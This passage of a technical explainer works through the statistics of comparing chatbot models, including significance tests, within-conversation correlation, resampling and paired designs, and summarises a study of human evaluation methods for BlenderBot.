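$$z = \frac{0.033 - 0.021}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.027 \times 0.973 / 800}} \approx 1.5$$

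This is below 1.96. If the two models had equal error rates, a gap at least this large would still appear about 14% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the larger model makes fewer errors. The same gap would be significant with about 1,400 independent replies per model, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 2,900.

Even a $z$ of 1.5 is too generous, because the 800 replies came from only 100 conversations. If a model misunderstands the topic in its second reply, it may repeat the mistake in the third and fourth. Some topics are also harder than others, and some people ask harder questions. With $m$ replies per conversation and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

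$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With eight replies and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.7. The 800 replies then give as much information as about 470 independent ones, and $z$ falls to 1.1. If all the replies in a conversation were right or wrong together, $z$ would be only 0.5. The same problem affects preferences if judges choose the better reply at every turn. With six turns per conversation and the same correlation, the number of judgments needed rises from 267 to 400, and from 540 to 810.

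The size of this effect varies a lot between datasets. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one reading test but only 1.10 times as large on another. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied correlations between measurements of individual turns. On counselling conversations, treating each conversation as one unit widened the confidence intervals by a median factor of 1.7. In a set of 202 chatbot conversations, 30 of 65 apparently significant findings failed after a similar correction. That failure rate isn't typical, because one user contributed 79% of the chatbot data and none of the findings failed on a collection of everyday conversations.

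The usual remedy is to resample whole conversations. A computer draws 100 conversations at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between the models' scores. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the gap depends on which conversations happened to be in the test.

Testing both models on the same conversations helps as well, because difficult messages then affect both. Suppose the two models reply to the same 800 messages, each from a separate conversation, and make 26 and 17 errors. If 12 of those errors are on the same messages, only the other 14 and 5 distinguish the models, and

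$$z = \frac{14 - 5}{\sqrt{14 + 5}} \approx 2.1$$

The error rates are almost the same as BlenderBot 3's, but the difference is now significant.

Testing three scores also raises the probability of at least one false positive, which would be about 14% if the tests were independent. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes Holm's correction for this and a calculator for the required sample size.

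### How the human evaluation method changes the result

People can compare two replies fairly only if both respond to the same conversation. Fixed conversation histories make this easy, but they can't show whether a model repeats or contradicts itself over time. To test that, people need to hold live conversations with each model.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared several ways of doing this. In pairwise per-turn evaluation, a person chatting with a bot sees two possible replies at each turn, one from each model, and the chosen reply continues the conversation. Pairwise per-dialogue evaluation is the ACUTE-EVAL method. In the single-model methods, people talk to one model and rate either each reply or the whole conversation. The table shows how often the 2.7B BlenderBot won on overall preference against three alternatives:

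| Compared with | Pairwise, per turn | Pairwise, per dialogue | Single-model, per turn | Single-model, per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| 90M BlenderBot | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| 2.7B model before fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

(For the single-model methods, the win rate is how often the 2.7B model scored higher when the researchers drew ratings for both models at random.)

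The pairwise methods were much better at detecting the difference in length, probably because judges saw long and short replies side by side. Per-turn comparisons were best at detecting fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues suggest that replies that make little sense are most obvious to the person receiving them.

For model size, whole-conversation ratings showed the biggest difference and pairwise per-turn judgments showed none. This is weak evidence about which method to use, because the 49% win rate in the per-turn judgments comes from about 40 conversations and has a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way. The researchers also excluded the first turn and counted each conversation as a single win because this separated the models best. A new study should make such choices before seeing the results.

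Excluding the first turn made a difference because the 2.7B model won only 26% of first turns against the 90M model. The reason may be that it was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". Judging only opening replies could have produced a clear but misleading win for the smaller model.

When two models are similar in size, a reasonable main test is to have raters compare whole conversations in pairs, with yes-or-no labels on each reply to help explain the result. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of one model at a time depended heavily on the day they were collected, so any study that uses such ratings should collect them for both models at the same time.

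### What to test next

| Pattern of results | Likeliest cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The gap vanishes under equal length limits | Reply length | Have people compare the long and short replies |
| The gap vanishes when each model has its own best decoding setting | Decoding that suited the smaller model | Repeat with those settings on new conversations |
| The gap changes direction between prompts | Choice or order of demonstrations | Add more sets and report the spread |
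| The larger model gets worse as demonstrations are added | Irrelevant details in the demonstrations | Count facts taken from the wrong source |
| The larger model is less faithful but equally factual | True additions from memory, or small talk | Sort the unsupported statements by type |
| The gap appears only when the source contradicts common knowledge | Reliance on memory, or safety training | Compare base and chat models on facts that both sizes know |
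| The gap appears in chat models but not in base models | Training after pretraining | Test versions from each training stage |
| The gap appears only in automatic scores | Bias in the judge | Correct the scores with a random human sample |
| The gap appears only in live conversations | Repetition or contradictions that build up | Label each reply for these problems |
| The gap survives all of these checks | Model size, or luck in one training run | Test a third size and a second family |
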